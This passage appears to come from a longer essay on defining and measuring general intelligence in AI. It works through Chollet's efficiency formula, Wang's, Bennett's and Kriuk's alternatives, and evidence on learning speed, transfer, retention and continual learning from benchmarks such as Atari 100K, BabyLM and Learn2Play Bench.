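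Developers can use built-in knowledge or training data to produce skill only where they can foresee the situations or collect examples of nearly all of them. Chollet cites a 2018 finding that 30 million examples were too few to teach a model to drive by ordinary supervised learning. Skill across a wide and unpredictable range of tasks is therefore much better evidence of generalization than skill at one game. This is why a hidden test of varied tasks was a reasonable reply to the switchboard of narrow programs. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, apply Chollet's point to today's leading commercial models. We can't tell from these models' high benchmark scores alone whether the scores reflect real progress or extensive optimization for known tasks.

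### Grades of generalization

Generalization, in Chollet's informal definition, is the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. He distinguishes several grades:

| Grade | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game |
| Local, or "robustness" | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many labelled ones |
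| Broad, or "flexibility" | Unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks | A household robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen |
| Extreme | New tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A person taking up an unfamiliar trade |

He uses "generality" for extreme generalization over the tasks that make up human life. One could add a further grade, universality, for handling any task anyone could practically attempt in our universe, but he does not consider this a reasonable goal. In 2019 he thought even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalization.

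A situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developer. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes rules for telling cats from dogs. The finished program has never processed a photograph, so all thousand are new to it, but classifying them correctly wouldn't show that it can generalize, because the engineer used them to write the rules. *Developer-aware generalization* counts only situations that are new to both the system and its developer, which amounts to treating the developer as part of the system.

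For humans, evolution takes the developer's place. People pass this stricter test too, because they can handle situations that none of their ancestors met. Benchmarks often don't include this test. Testing a program on new levels of a game it has practised measures only local generalization, and developers who have the software that generates the levels can produce as many practice levels as they like.

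### The formula

Chollet separates an *intelligent system* from the *skill programs* it produces. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. During training, a task presents the system with situations, scores its responses and gives feedback, and the system revises its program after each step. After training, an examiner freezes the latest program and tests it on further situations. The program's skill is its average result on such tests.

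The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is

*I* = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ *ω*<sub>T</sub> *θ*<sub>T</sub> Σ<sub>C</sub> *p*<sub>C</sub> *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *T* is a task. The average covers every task in the *scope*, the set of tasks the examiner is interested in.
- *θ*<sub>T</sub> is the skill threshold, the level at which the examiner counts the task as solved.
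- *ω*<sub>T</sub> is the value the examiner places on reaching that level.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning everything that passes between the task and the system during training. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold.
- *p*<sub>C</sub> is the probability of that curriculum. A system that reaches the threshold half the time gets about half the credit.
- *GD* is generalization difficulty, *P* is priors and *E* is experience. Each depends on the system and the task, and *GD* and *E* also depend on the curriculum.

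A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system itself can reach.

*GD*, *P* and *E* all use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as *H*. *H*(*a* | *b*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when it can use *b* for free. Let *Sol* be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the test, and *Sys*<sub>0</sub> the system as it is before training. Then

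*P* = [*H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol* | *Sys*<sub>0</sub>)] / *H*(*Sol*)

Suppose the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits to write down, but only 400 for someone with access to the untrained system. The system then supplies the other 600 bits, so *P* is 0.6. Built-in knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to *P*.

Experience is a sum over the steps of training:

*E* = Σ<sub>t</sub> [*H*(*Sol* | *Sys*<sub>t</sub>) − *H*(*Sol* | *Sys*<sub>t</sub>, *data*<sub>t</sub>)] / *H*(*Sol*)

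Each term is the amount of relevant information in the data at step *t* that the system doesn't already have. Noise adds nothing, and neither does repetition of what the system has already absorbed. If a fast learner takes in everything it needs in ten steps and a slow learner needs a hundred steps of the same lessons, the last ninety count as experience only for the slow learner.

Generalization difficulty is

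*GD* = *H*(*Sol* | *Train*, *Sys*<sub>0</sub>) / *H*(*Sol*)

where *Train* is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Chollet's prose describes *GD* as the share of the solution that *Train* and the initial system explain, but the formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which is what a measure of difficulty should give.

Chollet uses an example with points on a line to argue that the simplest account of past situations can leave out information that a system will need later. A learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule that only numbers above zero are true is very short and fits both points, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labelled −0.1 correctly.

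Under the same formula, a task adds nothing to the score if the lessons cover the test so thoroughly that *Train* already solves it. *GD* is then zero, however quickly the system learned the task.

### Two systems with equal skill

Suppose two systems learn the same ten board games to the same standard, and the shortest solution to each game takes 1,000 bits. If we set the values and thresholds to 1 and assume that both systems always succeed, each game contributes

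*GD* / (*P* + *E*)

A coached system starts with 600 relevant bits for each game. It absorbs only a sixth of the relevant information in its lessons, so it needs lessons containing 2,400 relevant bits to pick up the missing 400. A lean system starts with 100 bits and absorbs all 900 it is offered. The table gives plausible values of *GD* for both systems and for a fixed machine that starts with the complete solution to every game.

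| | *P* | *E* | *GD* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached system | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lean system | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fixed machine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These systems would perform equally well in a tournament, but on this measure the lean system is eight times as intelligent as the coached one, and the fixed machine has no intelligence.

The games' generalization difficulty (*GD*) differs between the two learners because it depends on what a system starts with. Leaving aside small constants, *GD* cannot exceed 1 − *P*, the share of the solution that the system lacked at the start. Priors therefore lower a score both by increasing the denominator and by limiting the numerator.

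A deterministic program can't produce information that was in neither its initial state nor its data. So if it finishes with the whole of the shortest solution, *P* and *E* can't both be close to zero, however good a learner it is. Their sum must be at least about 1, which is the lean system's total. The sum can be lower if a system reaches the threshold with some other program or makes a lucky random guess. Apart from such cases, a system scores high by wasting little of the available information and by learning more from the lessons than the simplest rule that fits them.

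### Breadth within the formula

Chollet's definition depends partly on breadth, although people often treat it as a rival to definitions based on breadth. The formula averages over a scope of tasks, and tasks that a system cannot learn add nothing to the total. If every task that a system can learn contributed 1, the average would be the share of tasks it can learn, which is its learnable range.

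Suppose an examiner chooses ten domains, one of which is board games. A specialist learner contributes 0.9 in board games and can't learn anything else, so its average score is 0.09. A generalist contributes 0.3 in every domain, so its average is 0.3. If the examiner reduces the scope to board games alone, the specialist scores higher, 0.9 to 0.3. By Chollet's grades, the specialist may be flexible, because it can adapt to unforeseen games, but it isn't general. If the scope shrinks further, to one game whose every situation the developer can foresee, generalization difficulty is zero, so even an excellent player scores zero.

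The formula reflects breadth only if the examiner fixes the scope beforehand and keeps the tasks that some systems fail. Chollet doesn't always do this. He also uses "scope" for the set of tasks a particular system can learn, and averaging over that set would give the specialist 0.9. For a fair comparison, he advises using tasks that all the systems can learn, which again leaves only board games. This isolates learning efficiency, but it removes the difference in breadth that many people would want a measure of general intelligence to capture.

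For AI, he chooses the scope of tasks that matter to humans. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all environments. He compares the mind to the human body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest or play basketball, but would be useless on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. When people look for the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, they come close to the best answer. When they look for the *longest* route, they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest rules, which is to always go to the farthest remaining point.

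### Wang's definition: adapting with too little

Pei Wang's definition of intelligence also makes learning essential, but doesn't provide a way to score it. Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The last part requires the system to meet three conditions. It must be *finite*, so it has to manage limited speed and memory. It must work in *real time*, with new tasks arriving at any moment and answers losing value as they get later. It must also be *open*, meaning that the tasks it may face can have any content, even content that conflicts with what it believes.

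Under these conditions no method can guarantee the best answer, because the system has to ignore some possibilities it has identified as relevant, and the future may not resemble the past. Wang therefore counts an adjustment as adaptive if it made sense given the system's past experience, whether or not it works. A farmer who plants according to the frost dates of the last twenty years has adapted, even if an unseasonable frost kills the crop.

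For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, like instinct in an animal or ordinary computation in a machine. His own AI system, NARS, has little built-in skill and is meant to acquire skills from experience. He acknowledges that a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and that nothing works in a completely unpredictable one.

The definition also excludes natural selection, which has an enormous learnable range given unlimited time. Wang counts only adaptation that occurs within a single system's lifetime and depends on its experience. Evolution produces variations without regard to experience and keeps those that turn out well.

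Legg and Hutter left resources out of their measure and called adding resource limits to a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, explicit or implicit, and that people don't usually think it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best. Wang seems right about how people use the word "intelligent", though an examiner could still measure efficiency separately.

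In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) object that Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. Their example is a bee, which can find its way home using landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarization of light on cloudy days, and a running record of its own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something very impressive but copes badly with shortage, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed. They suggest giving success at complex tasks a larger role in the definition.

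The composer is a better example than the bee. Crosby and Shevlin describe resilience like that of the bee's navigation as a "hard-won achievement", but the bee's resilience came mostly from natural selection. Chollet would compare the bee to a program whose engineers did the thinking. A human navigator, by contrast, might spend thirty years learning equally reliable methods. If the navigator now never meets a problem that requires adapting, Wang's definition seems to miss something that most people would call intelligence. Wang could reply that his assumption applies to a system's whole situation, which may include easy tasks, and that no real navigator has enough knowledge for every part of life.

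Later formulations differ mostly in emphasis. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang describes an ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources, which puts more emphasis on success. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, describes adapting to open environments with limited resources "according to certain principles". This wording leaves the principles open, so researchers who disagree about them can more easily agree on the definition.

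### Bennett's artificial scientist

*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) defines intelligence as adaptability, as Wang does. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and at least one more. The paper defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would have to choose which questions to pursue, plan useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

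Bennett intends this to cover both how fast a system adapts and how much energy it needs, and it can if tasks limit both. With those limits, a system that can learn plumbing from fifty examples on a laptop's power supply completes tasks that a less efficient system can't.

This way of comparing systems needs no weights, so it avoids disputes over how much law and plumbing should each count. But it often can't rank two systems. If one can do a million tasks and the other can do only one task outside that million, neither counts as more adaptable. It probably can't rank a machine against human scientists either, since the machine could easily surpass them at everything except some minor skill that requires fingers.

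Bennett's main objection to both Chollet and Legg and Hutter is that they treat intelligence as a property of software. Whether a program succeeds also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment, including the people who judge the result, so changing the hardware or the judges can make a successful program fail. Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes' separation of mind and body. The objection is strongest for robots, whose bodies affect what they can learn, and weaker when an examiner runs two programs on the same computer and scores them the same way.

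Bennett also says that both measures equate simplicity with generality. This is fair to Legg and Hutter but not to Chollet, whose example of points on a line is meant to show that the simplest rule can generalize badly. Chollet's view is therefore closer to Bennett's than Bennett suggests. Bennett favours rules that restrict behaviour as little as possible while still meeting the requirements, and reports that in experiments on binary arithmetic this improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest rule.

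Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, measures efficiency by how little human assistance a system needs. A system is adaptive to the extent that it performs competitively on diverse tasks without any *hyperparameters*, the settings that engineers choose by hand, such as how fast a network should change during training. Hyperparameters are easier to count than priors are to measure in bits. But a switchboard of narrow programs might have no hyperparameters, because its developers had already written in every answer.

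The table compares the costs that each definition takes into account.

| Definition | What lowers a system's standing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward lost while learning | Priors, earlier experience, computation |
| Chollet | Relevant priors and relevant experience | Computation, time, energy |
| Wang | Relying on fixed methods or unlimited resources | Whether the adaptation succeeds |
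| Bennett | Slow adaptation and high energy use | Any separate charge for priors |
| Kriuk | Settings that people choose by hand | Data, computation, built-in answers |

Chollet left out computation, time and energy because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful target for research in 2019. He suggests adding them for particular purposes, along with a term for risk. Risk matters because an animal that learns which snakes are venomous by trying them all may need few examples, but will probably die before it finishes learning.

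### Objections to measuring efficiency

Nobody can calculate a score from Chollet's formula, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, and nobody knows the shortest program for a skill such as plumbing. As Bennett points out, the scores also depend on the reference machine. The choice of machine can matter a great deal when the solution is short. Suppose a second machine needs 500 extra bits to write the 1,000-bit solution from scratch, but no extra bits when it can use the lean system's initial state. The lean system's priors then rise from 0.1 to 0.4, though the system itself is unchanged.

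An examiner can often rank systems without calculating the terms in Chollet's definition. If two systems have the same priors and face the same tasks with the same threshold, the one that reaches the threshold with less experience is more intelligent. The number of examples a system needs is a rough measure of its experience. Chollet recommends this comparison because he thinks fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical.

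To compare machines with people, Chollet proposes tests that require only the knowledge psychologists think humans have from birth: expectations about objects and about agents with goals, a sense of small numbers, and basic geometry. He designed his puzzle test, ARC, this way. He acknowledges that the list of innate human knowledge is unsettled and that ARC doesn't quantify generalization difficulty. So the formula is better seen as a guide to what an examiner should hold constant than as a way to calculate scores.

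Another objection is that a system can learn slowly and still become highly capable. A medical program might need the records of a hundred million patients to become better than any doctor at diagnosis. It could score far below a student who reached a basic standard after seeing fifty patients, but a sick person would be right to consult the program. Chollet uses a separate term, *potential*, for the highest skill a system can reach, and he doesn't regard comparing potential as comparing intelligence. He also says that efficiency can't be meaningfully compared between systems that end up at very different levels. His position is consistent, but it means that a hospital couldn't use his measure to decide which system to use.

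The untrained learner in the workshop would get a high score before its first day of work, and calling a system highly intelligent when it can't yet do anything may also seem strange. Ordinary usage partly supports Chollet, since people call children bright long before they know much. The threshold also excludes systems that start quickly but never become competent, because curricula that end below it don't count. This avoids a fault in Goertzel's and Yudkowsky's formulas, which can give a high score to a system that achieves almost nothing using almost no resources.

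But the score also depends on which curricula are likely. The same child would score lower in a town with bad schools, where fewer of the lessons would bring the child to the threshold. Chollet accepts that better curricula raise the intelligence a system expresses. To measure the child rather than the schools, an examiner would have to give every child the same range of lessons.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a prior. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world from built-in strategies for learning, and argues that a test shouldn't control for the strategies because they are the intelligence the test is meant to measure. The formula makes no such exception, since *P* includes anything in the initial system that helps to specify the solution. He admits that the line between knowledge and strategies is a matter of judgement. For example, the brain's machinery for finding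 its way around could count as knowledge of space or as a way of learning about places.

The starting time also affects the comparison between the electrician and the school leaver. Suppose the ability to install solar panels takes 1,000 bits, and both people were born with 100. The electrician gained another 600 during an apprenticeship and gets the last 300 from a course on solar panels. The school leaver learns all 900 from a longer course. Neither wastes anything, so *P* + *E* is 1 for both, and we can give each the highest *GD* their priors allow.

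| When the examiner starts counting | Electrician's score | School leaver's score |
|---|---|---|
| At birth | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| At the start of the solar course | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the examiner counts experience from birth, the apprenticeship is included and the two are equally intelligent, but if the examiner starts counting at the course, the apprenticeship becomes a prior and the school leaver looks three times as intelligent. Chollet avoids this choice in his basic setup by assuming that a system begins every task with only its built-in priors, although he says the setup could be extended to lifelong learning. Birth is a natural starting point for people, but an AI model has no equally obvious one, because an examiner could start before or after pretraining.

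## Speed of learning and depth of mastery

After deciding when to start counting, an examiner must choose whether to measure learning speed by the number of games played, the hours elapsed, the computation performed or the energy used. These measures often rank learners differently.

### Units of learning speed

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), learned very fast by one measure and very slowly by another. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program learned by playing itself, starting from random play with the rules but no human games. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used those estimates to choose each move. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the final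 result.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. After about four hours it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished program won 28 games and drew the other 72.

Compare this with an imagined human master who plays 50,000 games during 10,000 hours of practice, spread over ten years.

| Unit | AlphaZero | Human master |
|---|---|---|
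| Games | 44 million | 50,000 |
| Clock time | 9 hours | 10 years |
| Energy | about 4,600 kWh | about 200 kWh |

The energy figures are rough estimates that assume 100 watts for each of the 5,064 chips DeepMind used and 20 watts for a brain during practice. The table omits computation because nobody knows how much a brain performs. The master needs 880 times fewer games and perhaps 23 times less energy, but AlphaZero finishes almost 10,000 times sooner and becomes a much stronger player. It can do this because thousands of chips play at once, and a person can't divide up their practice in this way.

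It is debatable whether AlphaZero's games should count as experience. The program had the rules built in and needed no opponent, so we could regard its games as a kind of thinking, like a chess master working through variations at home. A surgeon can't practise this way, because nobody has an exact set of rules for how patients respond. The number of examples matters most when each one can do harm, such as injuring a patient or breaking a robot.

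The measures can also disagree about two programs. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, compared two on Atari 100K, a test that allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari video games. Scores are on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average person:

normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

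A program called BBF scored 0.84. With the same experience, MeanQ-BBF, which trains five such networks and averages their estimates, scored 0.96 but used about eight times as much computation. Extra computation doesn't always help. Making BBF's single network about five times larger lowered its score to 0.72, and training took 14 times as long.

These results don't show that averaging five networks is the best use of extra computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained BBF with two updates per action to save resources, although it performs best with eight. Someone with eight times the computing power might have closed some of the gap with that setting alone.

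### When learning curves cross

Suppose one learner solves 70% of problems after 10 trials but never gets above 75%, while another solves 20% after 10 trials and 99% after a million. If the slow learner improves by the same amount with each tenfold increase in practice, it gains 15.8 percentage points each time.

| Skill threshold | Trials the fast learner needs | Trials the slow learner needs |
|---|---|---|
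| 50% | fewer than 10 | about 800 |
| 70% | 10 | about 15,000 |
| 90% | never reaches it | about 270,000 |

If the examiner sets the threshold at 70%, the fast learner is about 1,500 times as efficient as the slow learner, but it fails at a threshold of 90%. If the examiner fixes the number of trials instead, the fast learner scores higher up to about 30,000 trials, where the curves cross, and the slow learner scores higher after that.

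The crossing point comes later if the learners have to work while they learn, because early failures then count too. The slow learner overtakes the fast one in *total* problems solved only after about 80,000 trials.

So we can't say which learner is more intelligent until someone chooses a threshold or a budget. The intended use sometimes settles that choice. In the first week of an epidemic, a hospital may have only ten patients to learn from, so it needs the fast learner. A company that sorts a billion letters a year should choose the slow one. There is a good argument for using small budgets to judge *general* intelligence, since most unfamiliar situations don't offer a million trials. But the argument is weaker for machines, because they can be copied after training. If a company makes a million copies of the slow learner, its million training trials average one per copy.

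One learner can also be faster than another but reach a similar final level. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared people and language models in repeated games against simple programs with exploitable patterns in their strategies. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reached a near-optimal win rate sooner than people did, but people eventually won at a similar rate. A test of ability based on these games would therefore have found a large difference early on and almost none by the end.

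### People and programs on video games

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes how 300 people and several programs played 90 simple Atari-style games. Players had to work out the rules for themselves. In Bait, for example, they had to push boxes into holes to clear a path to the key that unlocked the exit.

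The researchers combined speed and depth into one measure of learning efficiency. If a player wins *W* of a game's *L* levels in *n* steps, then

*κ* = (*W* / *L*) × (*W* / *n*)

Winning all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps gives a score of 0.005, as does winning only one of the five in 40 steps. The formula therefore determines how much extra speed offsets a loss of depth, and another formula could weigh the two differently.

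The differences in this study were so large that the exact formula hardly matters. DDQN, a standard program that adjusts a neural network by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. The median person finished all five levels of Bait in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and hadn't solved the rest after a million.

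The researchers' own program, EMPA, was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. It forms explicit hypotheses about what each kind of object does, then plans actions to test them. But the researchers gave it the objects as ready-made symbols, and it wrote its hypotheses in the same language the games were written in. Its results show how much the right priors can speed up learning, and people had helpful priors too. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that DDQN was never designed to learn this quickly. People usually finish a game within 1,000 actions, while DDQN is still acting at random.

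Programs have since caught up with people on some real Atari games. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) cites a 2017 study in which people learned Atari games orders of magnitude faster than the leading programs, even when both reached the same level. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero V2, which plans using a learned model of the game, the leader on the Atari 100K benchmark. By November 2026, MeanQ-BBF had scored 0.96, close to average human performance after about two hours of play. But that score averages only the middle half of the results, and the benchmark leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory.

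The human baseline is also low. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some programs with far more practice average over 100 times the score of a person who has played for two hours, but remain well behind human world records. A program can therefore be "superhuman" on this scale without matching the mastery of the best human players.

EfficientZero V2 did much worse on games like those in the 2021 study. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 32 people and eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. EfficientZero V2 and DDQN needed orders of magnitude more experience than people. The reasoning models, with their parameters unchanged, took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. On some games, such as Lemmings, the reasoning models solved far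 fewer levels than people.

People were better than the models at using what they had just learned. After their first win on a level, people needed a median of 32 steps for each new win, while the models needed between 45 and 88. Smaller models often repeated their entire winning route, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their written reasoning. The models had also read an enormous amount of text beforehand, and their instructions included general hints about how such games work. They learned the games about as quickly as people only if we don't count pretraining.

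### Depth and understanding that transfers

In terms of the learning curve *s*(*n*), a learner's depth is

*D* = lim *s*(*n*) as *n* → ∞

Nobody can practise forever, so an examiner can measure only the best level a learner has reached so far, which can be below the learner's limit. For example, DeepMind trained an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, for about 100 times as long as AlphaZero, so AlphaZero may have been well short of its limit at Go when its training ended.

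A learner can reach great depth without acquiring much that helps with anything else. One way to measure transfer is to calculate how much practice a learner saves on a new task because of an earlier one. If it needs *n* trials to reach a given level from scratch, and *n*′ trials after learning the earlier task, then

savings = 1 − *n*′ / *n*

Someone who would normally need 200 games to become a decent shogi player, but needs only 80 after learning chess, has saved 60% of the games. If they needed more than 200 after learning chess, the savings would be negative.

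AlphaZero's learning algorithm worked for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The algorithm can therefore learn more games than any one of the trained networks can play well, and people who disagree about whether AlphaZero is general or narrow may be referring to different things, the algorithm or a trained network.

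Transfer can fail even within a single game. In Butterflies, the player has to catch moving butterflies before they touch all the cocoons. DDQN won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but did not win the fifth within a million, because of a subtle change in the obstacle layout. People had no trouble with the change. Anyone who tested DDQN only on the first four levels would have concluded that it had mastered the game.

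Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, used a similar contrast to explain why AI models do so well on tests but less well in practice. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like a more extreme version of the first.

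The example is persuasive because we assume that the second student has something besides those 100 hours that will help with other work. The hours alone aren't evidence of this. The second student might have done well because the contest happened to suit them, and the first might have done just as well after 100 hours and then kept going. To find out, an examiner would have to give both students a new kind of problem.

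Sutskever also says that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but knows it "more deeply", meaning that the teenager wouldn't make certain basic mistakes. Avoiding such mistakes is closer to reliability and transfer than to depth as defined here, since the models surpass most teenagers at programming.

### Language from a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much language a model can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the latest round, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Researchers train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Ordinary language models train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). One trillion words is 10,000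 times the larger limit.

Language models can learn a lot of grammar from small amounts of text. One of the tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 32 models in the 2025 round did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. All of them fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

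Results from the 2026 round are similarly uneven. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English BLiMP score of 80.75% in the 100-million-word track in early May. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track on 8 September. They scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50%, and 36% to 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5%. Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out its own research programme, produced the entry with the highest overall score.

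This suggests that children learn more from each word than these models do, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the models had only text. A child who hears that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box has also watched people move things and has probably hidden things too. Some of the difference in physical knowledge may therefore reflect what children experience rather than how efficiently they learn from it.

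BabyLM also separates two of the units of speed, data and computation. It limits the number of words in the training material and how many times a model can go through them, but not the amount of computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores in the two text-only tracks. The most effective entries changed the training objective or the model's design.

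The organisers had also hoped to use simple written prompts in place of some of the tests that require extra training. They gave up because models trained on so little text don't reliably develop in-context learning, which is improvement from material in the current input. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for it appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). So a model that can pick up a new game in a few hundred steps may be that fast because of a very long, slow period of earlier learning.

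### Retention

A learner can be fast and reach great depth but forget everything by the next day. If a learner's skill is *s*<sub>0</sub> before practice, *s*<sub>1</sub> right after it and *s*<sub>2</sub> some time later, the share of the improvement that it retains is

*R* = (*s*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>)

A student who improves from 20% to 80% during a course and scores 65% a month later has retained three quarters of the improvement. A language model might improve as much from worked examples in its input, but if the next session starts without them, its score falls back to 20% and it has retained nothing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 likewise retained nothing on the Hendrycks group's memory tests.

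In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference retention makes. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that pretraining was unlikely to cover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch, rather than hard work, leads to promotion. AI agents played each game five or ten times. The *learning gain* is the average score in the last two or three plays minus the average in the first two or three, with scores normalised for each game.

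| What the agent could use from earlier plays | Gain, Kimi K3 | Gain, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete records in its input | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Lessons it had written for itself | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| Saved material and tools, consulted as it chose | +17.1 | +21.3 |

Agents that kept nothing from earlier plays didn't improve from one play to the next, though they could learn within each play. The −5.1 also indicates how noisy the measure is, because an agent that remembers nothing has no obvious reason to get worse. The small differences between complete records and written lessons may therefore be noise.

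Saved notes can also preserve mistakes. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent tried a combination that failed, and the software around it added a rule to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could have checked what had happened. But a full record gets longer with every play, and the software has to drop the oldest parts when they no longer fit in the model's input.

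Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, by 25.2 points, but Claude Opus 5.5, which gained 23.0, had the highest average and peak scores. This is partly because an agent that starts well has less room to improve. Li and colleagues also report that top human players beat the best agent, but this depends on how many people count as top players. The best person had a peak score of 84.3, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, but the best three people averaged 79.1.

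### Continual learning

*Continual learning* means acquiring new skills over a long period while keeping the old ones. In neural networks the main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. Training on new material changes parameters that older skills depend on, so a network that learns plumbing may get worse at law.

Yang and colleagues dealt with a small version of this problem in their BabyLM work. They trained an existing model to make more use of distant context while penalising changes to its predictions on ordinary text. Two runs of this method did better than ordinary continued training. But the overall score rose only from 42.02 to 42.25, and learning one more skill is much easier than learning hundreds in a row.

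Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he describes catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable" with an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is only an approximation that it must keep updating. This is a good reason to want continual learning, but it isn't evidence that continual backprop works at the scale of today's largest models.

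Others adjust a model while it is in use. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a robot's *world model*, which predicts the results of the robot's actions. If an object turns out to be lighter than expected, the model can correct for this during planning. This helps with the immediate task but does not show that the model will retain the correction in the long term.

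Sutskever thinks continual learning changes what people should mean by AGI. He told Patel that the term arose as a reaction to narrow programs like chess computers, and that pretraining then reinforced it by making models better at nearly everything at once. People came to imagine a finished system that can do every job. But by that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He would rather build something like a very bright and eager 15-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

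Patel separates this from sample efficiency. A model might need few examples and still be hard to teach on the job, because engineers must design a training task with an automatic score for each lesson. A new researcher can learn just by watching a colleague and talking things through. Patel also points out that many copies of a model could each learn a different job and then combine what they learned, which people can't do. A single model could then do every job. This depends on solving or working around catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages what was learned before.

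Whether generality includes continual learning depends on the definition. The formula for learnable range starts the system from the same state in each domain, so a learner that forgets everything can still have a range of 1. But a learner must keep its skills to build up performance breadth. Suppose the learner in the workshop forgets any job after ten weeks without practice and never goes back to an old one. It can still learn any of the thousand jobs, but it will never know how to do more than about ten at any time.

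A person with severe amnesia is a harder case, because they may still reason well and follow a conversation even though they can no longer form lasting memories. Most people wouldn't say that such a person has lost their general intelligence, but the person would struggle to take up a new profession. This suggests that continual learning matters less to how well an intelligent system thinks at a given moment than to what it can become, which is what Sutskever describes with his 15-year-old.

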